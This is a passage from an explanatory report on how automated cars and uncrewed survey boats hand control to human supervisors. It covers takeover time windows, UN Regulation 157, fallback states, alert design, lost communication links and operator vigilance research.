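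This is enough for an operator seated at the controls. Rødseth and Wennersberg think an operator in a remote centre would very likely need less than a minute, although they base this partly on an experiment with car drivers. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites early experiments on inland vessels suggesting that takeovers may take more than 20 seconds even in simple situations. Either figure leaves several minutes to spare.

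It would also be enough for the average ship's master in Wróbel and colleagues' survey, who needed 2.9 minutes in an emergency, but not for the slowest, who needed ten. At 19 knots, the gap closes by almost 3.2 miles in ten minutes, so the two vessels would meet before that master was ready. The radar would have to detect the ship at about 4.4 miles to give the slowest master enough time, and at about 7.5 miles for crew who need 20 minutes because they are asleep. Rødseth and Wennersberg consider a 20-minute warning feasible on the open sea in fair weather with a good long-range radar.

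The 6.3 minutes falls to 3.2, before subtracting delays, if the radar first detects the ship at 2 miles. If the ship is also doing 20 knots instead of 15, the window is 2.5 minutes, or just under two after the same delays. A seated operator could still intervene in that time, but the average master could not.

The window also depends on the boat's direction. When the boat turns onto its next line and heads away from the ship, the closing speed drops to 11 knots, and the window for a ship 3 miles away is almost 11 minutes. Stopping the boat lengthens the window only from 6.3 to 8 minutes, because the ship still approaches at 15 knots. It also leaves the boat in the ship's path.

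### A speedboat 300 metres away

Now suppose the boat's sensors detect a speedboat 300 m ahead, approaching at 25 knots. The closing speed is 29 knots, or 14.9 metres a second, so the boats will collide in about 20 seconds.

The supervisor has much less time than that. If the survey boat must begin to turn when the speedboat is 100 m away, 13 seconds remain. Allowing three seconds for detection and two for the link leaves about eight. Christensen and colleagues also cite a study of remote operators in which the outcome of a takeover depended on whether they had 20 seconds or 60, so it would be unwise to rely on a person even with the full 20 seconds. The survey boat therefore has to turn away by itself and report afterwards.

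Better sensors could in principle give the supervisor enough time to intervene. To allow a minute for the supervisor and five seconds for the same delays, the boat would have to detect the speedboat at about 1,070 m. Detecting a small craft among waves at that range is difficult, particularly if the craft does not broadcast its position.

The time the machine spends interpreting the scene also shortens the intervention window. Christensen and colleagues built a system to act between an alert and a human takeover. When a fast detector flags an unusual camera image, a vision-language model, which interprets pictures and text together, chooses a cautious path from a set of candidates or holds the boat in position. The system can respond to what an object means, such as a flag signalling divers in the water. In tests on 40 harbour scenes, models that answered in under ten seconds interpreted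 the scenes nearly as well as slower ones.

Taking ten seconds is reasonable when the hazard is a stationary flag some way ahead or a ship 3 miles off, but for the speedboat it would use up half the time to impact. Ordinary collision avoidance, which needs only the speedboat's position and movement, has to handle that case.

### A car at two speeds

United Nations rules for automated lane keeping give the driver at least ten seconds after an ordinary takeover request. According to RDW's *ALKS*, a page from the Dutch vehicle authority, the original rules allowed automated driving at up to 60 km/h, and a later version raised the limit to 130 km/h. In ten seconds, a car travels 167 m at 60 km/h and 361 m at 130 km/h.

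The driver also needs room to act at the end of those ten seconds. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) treats a collision risk as imminent if the car cannot avoid the collision by braking at less than 5 metres per second squared. Braking at that rate, a car needs about 28 m to stop from 60 km/h and 130 m from 130 km/h. To give the driver ten seconds and still be able to stop before a stationary obstacle without braking harder than this, the car would have to recognise the obstacle from about 195 m away at 60 km/h and 490 m at 130 km/h. It would need this range even with worn sensors, because the regulation's definition of detection range allows for wear over the system's lifetime.

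A car that slows down while it waits for the driver to take over does not need to see as far ahead. If it brakes gently from 130 km/h, at 2 metres per second squared, it covers 261 m in the ten seconds instead of 361 m, and slows to 58 km/h. The driver can then stop in another 26 m, so the car needs to recognise the obstacle at about 290 m instead of 490 m. However, drivers behind may not expect a car to slow down so much on an open motorway.

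The regulation distinguishes planned events, such as reaching a motorway exit, from unplanned ones, such as bad weather or a load falling from a lorry. A map can show the exit many minutes ahead, regardless of sensor range, so the car can give as much notice as the designer chooses. But if a load lands 50 m in front of a car travelling at 130 km/h, the car will reach it in 1.4 seconds. That leaves no time for a ten-second takeover request, so the system has to brake or swerve by itself.

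### Fixed and adaptive windows

A fixed window gives every supervisor the same time to intervene. Drivers can learn what to expect, and a regulator can easily test whether the car provides it. But the length of the window is hard to choose. Liang and colleagues tabulate experiments with windows of 2 to 60 seconds, and the recommendations from those experiments range from 5 to 15 seconds. A 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues helped make seven seconds a common choice, although it found that drivers still had a poor grasp of the situation after that time. Another study found seven seconds suitable between 100 and 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h.

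An adaptive window changes with the driver and the situation. Liang and colleagues define it as the driver's predicted takeover time plus a buffer. The buffer leaves time to complete the manoeuvre and allows for errors in the prediction. They compared recommended windows with measured takeover times across ten experiments. Drivers took 2.65 seconds on average, and the average buffer was 6 seconds, so most of the window came after the driver had started to act. These averages are only a rough guide because the experiments used different standards for a good takeover.

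In *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang (2026) studied the buffer more closely. In a simulator, 57 drivers each faced nine situations that combined three levels of traffic with three versions of a memory task. The car always gave them seven seconds to take over. Nobody crashed, but in heavier traffic the drivers braked harder, felt less safe and were less satisfied with their takeovers. Safety and comfort were best when drivers had five to six seconds left after taking control.

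Because the window was always seven seconds, the drivers with five or six seconds left were the ones who had taken over within one or two. They may have done well because they had more time left, or because they were more alert or faced an easier situation. The experiment cannot separate these explanations or show what happens with buffers longer than seven seconds.

Most drivers said they would have liked a longer window. A line fitted to their answers gives a preferred window of 0.86 times the takeover time plus 6.14 seconds, or about 7.9 seconds for someone who takes over in two seconds and 11.3 for someone who takes six. Liang's rule, based on these preferences, adds 6.35 seconds to a predicted takeover time of up to three seconds and 5.30 seconds to a longer one. Its average error against the windows drivers wanted was 13 per cent smaller than that of a fixed seven-second window.

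The rule wrongly gives a slower driver less time at the three-second boundary. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds gets a 9.35-second window, while one with a predicted time of 3.1 seconds gets 8.4 seconds. A production system would need to remove this drop and be tested with real adaptive windows, which none of the 57 drivers experienced.

Takeover time is also hard to predict. Liang's most accurate model was wrong by about 0.9 seconds on average, and it relied partly on drivers' own ratings of their spare mental capacity, which a car would have to infer from cameras or other sensors. A model with this average error could still predict three seconds for the rare driver who takes 20. A safe system would therefore add its buffer to a pessimistic prediction.

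Adapting the window changes when the machine issues its request, but not how much time the situation allows. If the speedboat is 20 seconds away and the supervisor needs a minute, the supervised boat has to act alone, however well it predicts the supervisor's response. Liang limits her method to cases the car can foresee, such as roadworks or the end of a motorway.

### The cost of an early request

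Even when the machine has plenty of time, issuing the request as soon as anything appears may not be safest, because the earlier the request, the less certain the problem. A ship 3 miles away has more than six minutes to change course without any help from the survey boat. A supervisor who repeatedly responds to such alerts and finds nothing to do will learn to respond more slowly.

Liang and colleagues point out that drivers may also mistake an early request for a false alarm if they cannot yet see the reason for it. They describe an upside-down U, in which the outcome improves as the window grows beyond the time the driver needs, then slowly worsens as the window becomes unnecessarily long. They drew this curve from the general pattern of earlier studies and did not fit it to data, so it does not show where the peak lies. The peak may also differ between people. In one study they review,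 older drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15.

At sea, requesting intervention earlier also increases the number of ships that can trigger a request. The boat needs about 7.5 miles of warning for a sleeping crew. If traffic is evenly spread, a circle of that radius will contain about six times as many ships as one with a 3-mile radius. Most will pass at a safe distance, but the software may not be able to tell which ones in time to let the crew sleep.

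A sensible rule is to alert the supervisor only when the time left has fallen to what a slow supervisor needs, plus a buffer for errors in the calculation. For a seated operator who needs at most one minute, with another minute as a buffer, the survey boat could wait until the ship was a little over 1.6 miles away. By then the ship might have turned, and there would be nothing to report. If an object first appears with less time left than this, the boat should start avoiding it and alert the supervisor at the same moment.

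### Checking a window by trial

A calculated window depends on assumptions about sensors, links and people, so the owner needs to test it. The simplest test is to run many takeovers and count the failures. A takeover should count as a failure if the supervisor was not ready before the last safe point, even if nothing was damaged, because a good fallback can prevent a collision when the supervisor responds late.

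Suppose the supervisor fails in 1 per cent of takeovers. The chance of a success is then 0.99, and the chance of 300 successes in a row is:

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049, or about 5 per cent

If 300 takeovers all succeed, the trial supports a failure rate below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This means that if the true rate were 1 per cent or higher, 300 successes in a row would happen at most about one time in 20. When no takeover fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of trials, as with the accident-free tractor hours in California. Showing a rate below 0.1 per cent therefore takes about 3,000 takeovers without a failure. If one takeover fails, the testers need about 470 in total to support the 1 per cent limit.

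A rate just under 1 per cent may not be good enough. At that rate, a car that issued one request a day could still have three failures a year. The same rate might be acceptable for a survey boat that can turn away safely by itself, because each failure would waste some survey time but do little other harm.

The calculation also assumes that the takeovers are independent. They are not if some people are consistently slow, as some were in the British driving study. Only 57 people performed Liang's 513 crash-free takeovers, so the true crash rate could exceed the calculated upper limit of about 0.6 per cent. Three hundred takeovers by 300 people are therefore much stronger evidence than 30 by each of ten people.

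The trial has to resemble real use in other ways. Liang's drivers practised for ten minutes and then received each request within a minute of setting off, so they had little time to become bored. For a remote operations centre, a realistic trial would include night shifts, slow satellite links and operators with several boats to watch, and nobody would know when the next request was coming. It would also use real vessels as hazards, because a trial in which a tester triggers every request by hand measures the operator's response but not whether the radar detects ships in time.

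Difficult conditions need enough trials of their own. If only 30 of the 300 takeovers happen at night and all succeed, the failure rate at night could still be almost 10 per cent. A centre with six operators, each facing two surprise requests a week, would take 25 weeks to complete 300 trials. More frequent tests would finish sooner, but the operators would learn to expect them.

The owner should set the number of trials in advance. If a takeover fails and the owner improves the alarm, the owner can fairly restart the count from zero. If the true failure rate is 1 per cent, an owner who restarts without changing anything has a 5 per cent chance of passing on each attempt and will eventually pass.

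## Requesting a takeover and acting when nobody responds

A machine that can calculate how long it will stay safe still has to get somebody to respond in that time, and it needs a plan for when nobody does. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads, sets out what should happen in both cases almost second by second. It was first written for passenger cars only, but the version in force since January 2023 also covers vans, lorries and buses.

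### What sets off a request

UN Regulation 157 calls a takeover request a transition demand, and its timing depends on whether the event that prompts it is known in advance. For a planned event, such as reaching the driver's exit, the car must start the demand early enough to stop before the exit if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 m in the ten seconds it must give the driver, then another 163 m while braking to a stop at 4 metres per second squared, the most it should normally use. It must therefore start the demand at least 524 m before the exit, unless it slows down while waiting. At 60 km/h, about 200 m is enough.

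The car has to start the demand as soon as it detects an unplanned event, such as fog or missing lane markings, or any failure that prevents the system from meeting the regulation. The driver can also set off a demand by unbuckling the seat belt, leaving the seat for more than a second, pressing a pedal or switching on the indicator.

A sleeping driver takes longer to detect. The car must have detected at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking and a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must demand that the driver take over. Ten seconds later it may begin to stop. A car that took the full time at each step would travel for 55 seconds, or about 2 km at 130 km/h, between the driver's last signs of being awake and the start of the stop. It would be driving itself throughout, so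 the delay is dangerous mainly if the car also needs the driver's help.

### From the first signal to a standstill

The table describes a car whose driver does not respond, assuming that the car stays at 130 km/h for ten seconds and then brakes steadily at 4 metres per second squared.

| Time since the demand began | What the car does | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Shows a picture of hands on a steering wheel, with a sound, a vibration or both. Stops any film or game on its own screens | 0 m |
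| 4 seconds at the latest | Makes the warning stronger and includes something the driver can feel | 144 m |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts the minimum risk manoeuvre: makes the signal more urgent, turns on the hazard lights and slows down | 361 m |
| 13 seconds | May start changing lanes to reach a safer stopping place (sooner in some cases) | 451 m |
| 19 seconds | Comes to a standstill with its hazard lights on | 524 m |

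In the regulation, a minimum risk manoeuvre is the car bringing itself to a standstill. The car must wait at least ten seconds before starting the manoeuvre, and the driver can still take over while the car is slowing. Until the manoeuvre starts, the car must keep driving. It may slow down, but it normally must not stop unless the situation requires it, for instance because something is blocking the lane.

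This sequence has two weaknesses. The rule about screens covers only the car's own displays, so a phone in the driver's hand stays on, and most phone users in the UCL study started driving without putting theirs away. The four-second limit is also the same for every event, and a manufacturer may escalate sooner when the problem is urgent but does not have to. Eriksson and Stanton's slowest driver took almost 26 seconds to take over with no sign of urgency, and by then the car in the table would have been stopped for about seven seconds.

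The car must stop where the risk is lowest in the circumstances, which may be on the hard shoulder, in an emergency refuge or in its own lane. Authorities may approve a system for speeds above 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during the manoeuvre, presumably because a stationary car in fast traffic is so dangerous. If the shoulder is too narrow, the car may stop across the line.

After the stop, the system switches itself off and the car stays where it is until somebody drives it. The driver cannot use the system again until they restart the engine. This prevents a driver who slept through one takeover demand from turning the system straight back on and going back to sleep.

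### What counts as taking over

A driver who brakes harder than the system slows the car and starts a transition demand, but has not taken over, because the system goes on steering. Under United Nations rules, the driver must also have control of the steering to switch the system off. The driver can turn the wheel firmly enough to overrule the system, brake or accelerate while holding the wheel, or use the off switch, which must have some protection against accidental presses.

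Once a takeover demand has begun, the driver can take over more easily, by taking hold of the wheel, provided the car confirms that the driver is attentive. Drivers count as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors or turning their head towards the driving task.

These conditions only partly match the experiments. Karimi and colleagues found that drivers generally took over fastest with the pedals, but under the regulation a foot on the brake begins to slow the car without completing the takeover. The attention test is also easy to pass. Distracted drivers in Kuehn and colleagues' simulator had their hands and feet in place well before they checked the mirror, so a driver could pass it without knowing whether the next lane was clear.

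The car may weaken or ignore a driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. After a takeover, it must not switch to a lesser assistance function that keeps steering or controlling the speed, because the driver might not know which driving tasks remained theirs. It may withdraw its steering support gradually, and emergency braking must stay on. A recorder stores each takeover demand, the reason for it and how the driver switched the system off, with timestamps accurate to one second.

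### Severe failures and imminent collisions

Ten seconds is too long to wait if the brakes have failed, so the United Nations allows the car to start the minimum risk manoeuvre immediately after a severe failure. The failure can be in the vehicle, such as a loss of power or a burst tyre, or in the automated driving system, such as a fault in an essential control unit. The manufacturer has to declare in advance which failures will trigger an immediate manoeuvre. The loss of one sensor does not normally count as severe, so the car has to issue an ordinary takeover demand and keep driving with its remaining sensors.

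After a severe failure, the car may no longer be able to do everything the regulation requires. It still has to aim for a safe handover to the driver, but may have no good way to achieve one. If the brakes fail, for example, the car urgently needs the driver's help, but the driver has fewer working controls.

An imminent collision calls for an emergency manoeuvre, in which the car brakes as hard as necessary, swerves or does both. Under the regulation, any braking above 5 metres per second squared is an emergency manoeuvre. The car may cross a lane marking only if its sensors cover enough of the surroundings and swerving is at least as safe as braking. The system may delay switching off until the danger has passed, even if the driver is trying to take over. It continues to drive afterwards, so a successful emergency stop need not involve the driver.

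A system approved for 130 km/h must detect objects at least 150 m ahead, a distance the car covers in just over four seconds. If a broken-down lorry first appears there, the car has to stop by itself. Braking at 5 metres per second squared takes 130 m, which leaves 20 m, or about half a second, for the car to recognise the lorry and start braking. The regulation requires the system to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle, so the driver's ten seconds are for problems that the car can handle on its own for at least that long.

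### What the 2026 rules add for fallback users

In June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved broader rules for automated driving. They apply to any system that performs the whole driving task within its ODD, whether or not it needs a fallback user. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, distinguishes ADSF-1 features, which need a fallback user who can resume control on request, from ADSF-2 features, which are designed to work without one.

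An ADSF-1 feature must check that the fallback user is ready before it hands over control. If there is no fallback user, or the user does not respond, the vehicle must reach a "mitigated risk condition", a safe and controlled state. These requirements resemble those of Regulation 157, under which the car checks that the driver is attentive and stops if the driver does not respond, but they are no longer confined to lane keeping on motorways.

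Manufacturers also have to prove more themselves. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's explainer on the drafts, they must build a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Judging whether a safety case allows enough time for a slow driver takes more expertise than timing a ten-second minimum, and the answer depends on what the driver may be doing. BSI's *Fallback user* (2023), an entry in a British standards vocabulary, requires the user to be able to intervene within a time that suits the permitted activities. A car that lets its driver play Tetris should therefore allow more time than one that permits only conversation.

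The experts had not settled how the fallback should differ between features with and without a fallback user. In April 2026, SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed correcting a draft guidance passage that would have held features without a fallback user to a lower standard. Under the proposed wording, both kinds must aim to stop in a safe place that complies with traffic rules after leaving their ODD. Four days later, UNECE's *ADS* (2026) recorded a proposal to remove another explanation because the working group had not fully explored the differences. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulations, summarised the group's list of future work. The list includes remote assistance, which was missing from the first versions, and handovers from full automation to driver assistance, which may leave a driver unsure who is steering. A later GlobalAutoRegs summary gives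 the end of October 2028 as the final milestone for the next round of amendments.

### The legal status of the two texts

The forum produced two documents with largely the same technical content under two treaties, and they do not have the same legal force.

The global technical regulation falls under a 1998 agreement whose parties include the United States, China and Canada. UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) reports that the agreement's committee established the regulation in June. The regulation does not bind manufacturers by itself. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), which the American road safety agency published before the vote, explains that each party is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of the text into national rules. A party that decides it cannot do so tells the forum why in writing.

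Draft Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, which the European Union, Japan and South Korea apply. Each regulation under this agreement binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. The agreement's committee approved the text in June. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July that, under the treaty, the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It would enter into force on the day it is adopted, except in countries that had objected or had said they would not yet apply it.

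The six months end in late January 2027, so Regulation 185 was still a draft in early December 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said in June that the new rules should enter into force about a month later, which does not fit the treaty's timetable for Regulation 185.

Regulation 157 therefore remains important for cars that need a driver to take over. It requires the system to perform the driving task instead of the driver, although Inside Global Tech groups it with driver assistance. The regulation may have changed since the 2023 version described here, because the Council of the EU listed it among many that the forum might amend in June 2026.

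### What an alert has to tell the supervisor

The picture of hands on a wheel shows drivers what to do but not why. A driver can look through the windscreen for the reason, although several of the Dutch driving assessors were unsettled when they looked and found none. A remote operator sees only what the boat sends, so the alert has to include more explanation.

IMO's code for autonomous ships has a chapter on alerts. IMO expects an alert when a critical system leaves its ODD, but this alert would be of limited use without further detail. The operator of the example survey boat would learn that the collision-avoidance system was outside its limits, but not whether a ship was coming.

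Wróbel and colleagues' survey of master mariners shows that ordinary alarms are often little help. 11 of 37 masters rated the bridge alarms ineffective in the most stressful emergency they could recall. They found the explanation from the officer on the bridge more helpful. Bridge alarms mainly serve an officer who is already there, so they may be poor at informing somebody who has just arrived. A remote operator taking over an uncrewed boat also arrives late, and has no officer on board to ask.

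The alert therefore has to supply what a good officer would. When the ship in the earlier example is 1.6 nautical miles ahead and closing at 19 knots, a useful alert would contain:

- the problem: a ship ahead, on a collision course
- the evidence: radar and AIS agree, but the camera cannot see the ship yet
- the time left: just under two minutes before the boat must begin to turn
- what the boat will do by itself: turn right at that moment
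- what the operator can do: take over now, or call the ship by radio

The time left and the boat's plan matter most in an alert. Without them, an operator may rush to steer a boat that is about to turn safely, or wait for a turn it has not planned. The evidence behind the alert lets the operator judge how far to trust it. If only the radar shows a ship, checking the camera may be a better first step than turning.

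One fault can set off several alarms. If a boat's generator stops, alarms for battery charge, the radar and the satellite link may soon follow. An operator who receives all four separately has to work out that they share a cause, so the software should group them and list the generator alarm first.

### Taking control and knowing who has it

The IMO wants override to be simple, independent and immediate. A simple override needs one obvious action, since a person who has just looked up from something else should not have to search through menus. An independent override still works when the software it overrules has crashed. A stop button that only sends a request to the steering program fails if that program freezes. An immediate override takes effect without waiting for the machine to finish its manoeuvre or accept the command.

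These aims can conflict. A single large button is simple and immediate, but someone may press it by accident. Regulation 157 suggests requiring a double press or a longer one, which adds perhaps a second. It also lets a car's automated system delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre, which a strict reading of "immediate" would rule out. This exception is defensible in a car, because a startled driver can cancel braking that was about to prevent a crash. The case for it is weaker on a ship whose avoidance turn takes minutes, because the person supervising has time to see that the software is wrong.

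Even a good override can leave people unsure who is in control. In a car under Regulation 157, the driver may be controlling the speed by braking while the system steers. At sea, a pilot may take the rudder and assume they also control the engine, while the autopilot holds the boat at 4 knots. Similarly, if a remote pilot hands the boat to a colleague at another desk, each may believe the other is steering.

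Regulation 157 requires a constant signal while the system is active, a change in that signal when a takeover demand begins, and another indication when the system switches off. A boat needs at least these signals. Its display should also show who or what controls the rudder, the engine and the survey plan, and a handover should take effect only when the person receiving control accepts it. The position of the controls also has to match the boat's movement. If the boat is turning hard right to avoid something and the pilot takes over with the joystick centred, the rudder may swing back to the middle and undo the turn. The software should either continue the turn until the pilot moves the joystick or show the pilot where to set it before taking over.

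Designers must also decide whether the machine should resume control when a person lets go of the controls. An automated car resumes driving after an emergency manoeuvre but stays stopped after a minimum risk manoeuvre. For a boat, a safe rule is to resume only when the pilot asks, unless the link drops while the pilot is steering. The software then has to take over because nobody else can.

### Choosing a fallback state

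The fallback state must be safer than carrying on, and it can rely only on what still works. A fallback state that suits one machine may be a poor choice for another.

| Fallback state | Where it suits | Main danger | What has to keep working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car stops in its lane | Slow traffic | A vehicle hits it from behind | Brakes and steering |
| Car stops on the hard shoulder | Motorway with a clear shoulder | Changing lanes to get there | Brakes, steering, side and rear sensors |
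| Tractor stops | Flat, enclosed field | It rolls, or its tool keeps running | Brakes and the tool's cut-off |
| Boat holds position | Quiet water with room around it | A ship approaches, or the current is too strong | Engine, steering and position sensor |
| Boat leaves traffic | Shipping lane or harbour approach | It meets other vessels on the way | Engine, steering and collision avoidance |
| Boat anchors | Shallow water with a suitable seabed | The anchor drags or catches a cable | Anchor gear and depth sensor |

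Stopping comes closest to being a complete fallback when the vehicle is a tractor, because few vehicles will run into it and its brakes can hold it until somebody arrives. But a sprayer left running behind a stationary tractor drenches one patch of the crop and anybody standing near it, and a mower's blades can injure the person who comes to find out what went wrong. A tractor that stops halfway across a farm track may also block lorries. The fallback should therefore shut off the tool and, where possible, move the tractor clear of the track before stopping it.

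### Why stopping can be dangerous at sea

A boat has no brakes to hold it in place, so if the engine stops, a current of one knot carries it about 31 m a minute. Holding position means running the engine against the current, which requires power, steering and a reliable position fix. The fault that triggered the fallback may have removed any of these. Drift is hard to detect without satellite positioning, and a 5-knot current pushes a boat with a top speed of 4 knots backwards even at full power.

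Other vessels make a bigger difference. Suppose the ship 3 nautical miles away keeps heading for the survey boat at 15 knots. If the boat holds its position, the ship will reach it in 12 minutes unless the ship's crew notice it and turn. If the boat turns at a right angle to the ship's course and continues at 4 knots, it will be 0.8 nautical miles to one side when the ship passes.

A boat holding position is also still "under way" in the collision regulations, because it is not anchored, aground or tied up. Another crew may expect it to keep clear when the rules require it to, and cannot see that its software has stopped navigating. Lights, signals and radio messages can warn that crew only if somebody is looking or listening. The helmsman near the Yangtze was asleep and did neither until the boat's operator woke him.

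Anchoring saves power and keeps the boat in one place, but it is not practical everywhere. A common rule of thumb is to let out at least five times the water's depth in line or chain. In the example block, which is 40 m deep, the boat would need 200 m, which is a lot for a boat 4.5 m long. It would also swing in a circle almost 400 m across as the wind and tide changed. Anchoring is easier in the shallower water of a harbour approach, but the boat may block the channel there.

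The owner therefore needs an ordered list of fallbacks, with conditions for each. If its engine, steering and collision avoidance work, the example boat could leave the shipping route and hold position in a waiting area chosen before departure. If the engine fails near rocks, the boat could drop an anchor. If the engine fails 50 miles offshore, where the boat would take about two days to drift to land, the owner has time to send another vessel, and warning nearby ships matters more than stopping the drift.

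### A cautious manoeuvre while the operator gets ready

The boat must act between the alert and the takeover, and a fixed response such as stopping may be wrong. Christensen and colleagues' 2025 system addresses this gap with a vision-language model that picks a cautious path or holds the boat in position. The system relies on cameras alone. Other software first draws short candidate paths that stay on the water, so the model cannot choose a path across a jetty, but it can still pick the worst candidate. The operator can override the model's choice at any time.

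The manoeuvre is meant to last only until the operator takes over. It does not change the voyage plan, which is consistent with IMO's distinction between avoiding a danger and changing the plan the master has approved.

The researchers compared the model's majority choice from three runs with the choices that people agreed on. The model did better than methods that used only the shapes and positions of objects. In scenes with a fire, its choices took the boat farther from the flames. A geometric method may treat a burning boat as an ordinary obstacle and pass close by, because the boat's shape doesn't show the danger of the fire. The researchers also ran the sequence on the water, from the alert through the manoeuvre to the operator's takeover.

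This is good evidence that such a model can be a useful addition, but weak evidence about how often it would fail. With only forty harbour scenes, the true rate of dangerous choices could be as high as 7 per cent even if every choice had been safe. Cameras also work worst in fog and darkness, when a boat is more likely to need help. Ordinary collision avoidance should therefore stay on and be able to overrule the model.

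### When the link is lost

When the boat loses its link to the operator, it cannot deliver a takeover request and the operator cannot override it. If the operator speaks to nearby ships through the boat's own radio, that contact is lost too. The boat therefore has to carry everything it needs to decide what to do next, including any vision-language model it uses, because it could not reach one on a distant server.

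The boat first needs a time limit after which silence counts as a lost link. Suppose the satellite connection drops for 20 seconds every hour. A boat that waited ten seconds would enter its fallback state 18 times during an 18-hour survey, and its operators would soon ask to have the feature disabled. Waiting a minute would avoid all 18 interruptions, but in that minute the distance between the boat and an oncoming 15-knot ship would shrink by almost 600 m while nobody ashore could help.

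How long the boat should wait for a response depends on what the person was doing. If the boat can detect and avoid ships by itself, it can safely finish its current line and then move to its waiting area. It should not start anything that requires approval, such as crossing the block at night to fill a gap. If the radar has failed and a pilot has been keeping watch through the cameras, losing the link leaves nobody on lookout. The boat should then abandon the survey almost at once, but it would have to move or hold position without being able to detect what was coming. Neither is safe, so an owner has good reason not to let the boat rely on a remote lookout where the link is unreliable.

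People ashore also need to know what the boat will do. After half an hour out of contact at 4 knots, it could be anywhere within 2 nautical miles of its last reported position. If it always takes the same route to the same waiting area, the operator can tell the coastguard and nearby ships where to expect it. A fallback that picks the best destination each time loses this advantage.

The boat can also be at risk when the connection returns. A command to turn left, sent just before the connection dropped, might arrive 40 seconds later and steer the boat into a vessel it has since avoided. Commands should therefore expire after a few seconds, and each picture should show when it was taken. The boat should keep control until the operator has seen a current picture and accepted the handover.

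## Keeping the supervisor able to intervene

A boat can issue a clear alert in good time and still get poor help, because the operator has stopped paying attention or is already dealing with another boat. Better automation can make both problems worse by leaving the operator less to do on each boat, which encourages the owner to give them more boats to watch.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

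Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), written mainly about industrial plants, gave the classic explanation of why supervisors struggle to take over. She argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator "an arbitrary collection of tasks". The hardest of these is taking over when something has gone wrong. The operator then needs more skill than usual, but automation has removed the routine work that kept those skills fresh.

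Skill with the controls fades without use, especially the sense of when to act and how strongly. Experienced plant operators can bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while beginners overshoot and have to keep correcting. A former expert who has spent months only monitoring may perform like a beginner. A boat pilot in this position might swing the bow past the intended heading and be unable to tell whether the steering is faulty or their skill has faded.

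People also forget knowledge they rarely use. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which later operators would not have. A remote centre that relies on experienced mariners could face the same problem when they retire.

Someone at the controls also keeps track of what the process is doing and what it will do next. Plant operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to develop this understanding. A supervisor who has to act at once has no time to do so.

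Bainbridge concluded from laboratory studies that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". For example, if one of a boat's two thrusters is losing power, the autopilot may keep the boat exactly on course by applying more and more rudder, until the rudder can turn no further.

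She based her argument on other people's studies and on experience in industrial plants, so an owner cannot use her paper to predict how fast a particular pilot will lose skill. Her argument applies less to emergencies that unfold in seconds, for which she recommended a reliable automatic response. A survey boat that turns away from a speedboat by itself is an example of such a response. Her argument applies most to takeovers that allow a few minutes, where the owner is relying on the pilot's judgement.

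### Attention during a quiet watch

The half-hour limit comes from work Norman Mackworth published in 1950. Participants watched a clock that occasionally skipped a second and had to note each skip; after 30 minutes, their performance fell drastically (Arholm, 2019, *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*). A remote operator has more to look at than a clock, so the same limit may not apply.

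In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) tested the question more directly. They had 32 people, some navigators and others video gamers, supervise one or three simulated vessels for either 5 or 30 minutes before something went wrong. Each participant first responded to a problem the automation had detected, and then to one they had to notice themselves. They had either 20 or 60 seconds to act, with or without software that helped them decide.

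The length of the wait affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance. Performance was worse with three vessels, with less time and without the decision software. Neither the navigators nor the gamers did better overall.

This suggests that half an hour of boredom matters less than having too many vessels or too little time. But Mackworth's participants only began to fail after about half an hour, and a working watch lasts much longer. The experiment's five factors, with two settings each, make 32 combinations, and there were only 32 participants, so it is better at detecting each factor's overall effect than at showing what happens when, for example, a bored operator has three vessels and 20 seconds.

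Interviews with working mariners give more cause for concern. In *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries*, Man and Persson (2026) studied 44 maritime professionals, 27 of them with a background in navigation, through visits, observation and interviews. Both work for ABB, an engineering company. Short-sea ferry crossings often take 10 to 30 minutes and repeat all day, and participants frequently named wandering minds and fading vigilance as risks of watching them from shore. Some navigators also expected their skills to decline as they stepped in less often. These are informed expectations about a job that few people do yet, and the study did not measure any decline.

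There is little long-term evidence on drivers. Most takeover experiments used journeys too short to show whether months of automated commuting make a driver worse at braking or judging a gap.

### Trust and missed failures

People watch a machine less closely when it rarely fails. Arholm reports that in several experiments, people noticed automation failures less often when the automation was more reliable. In a maritime study of 12 participants by Pazouki and colleagues (2018), all but one of those who had received no specific training missed an automation failure that triggered no alarm.

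A general warning may not prevent this. Arholm also describes a simulated flight task in which Skitka and colleagues (1999) taught participants that an automated aid was not fully reliable. Participants still relied on it too much when it failed, and they did worse overall than people who had no aid. Experience may not help either. In a 1994 study by Riley, pilots relied on automated help more than students did, even though the study did not involve airline-type automation.

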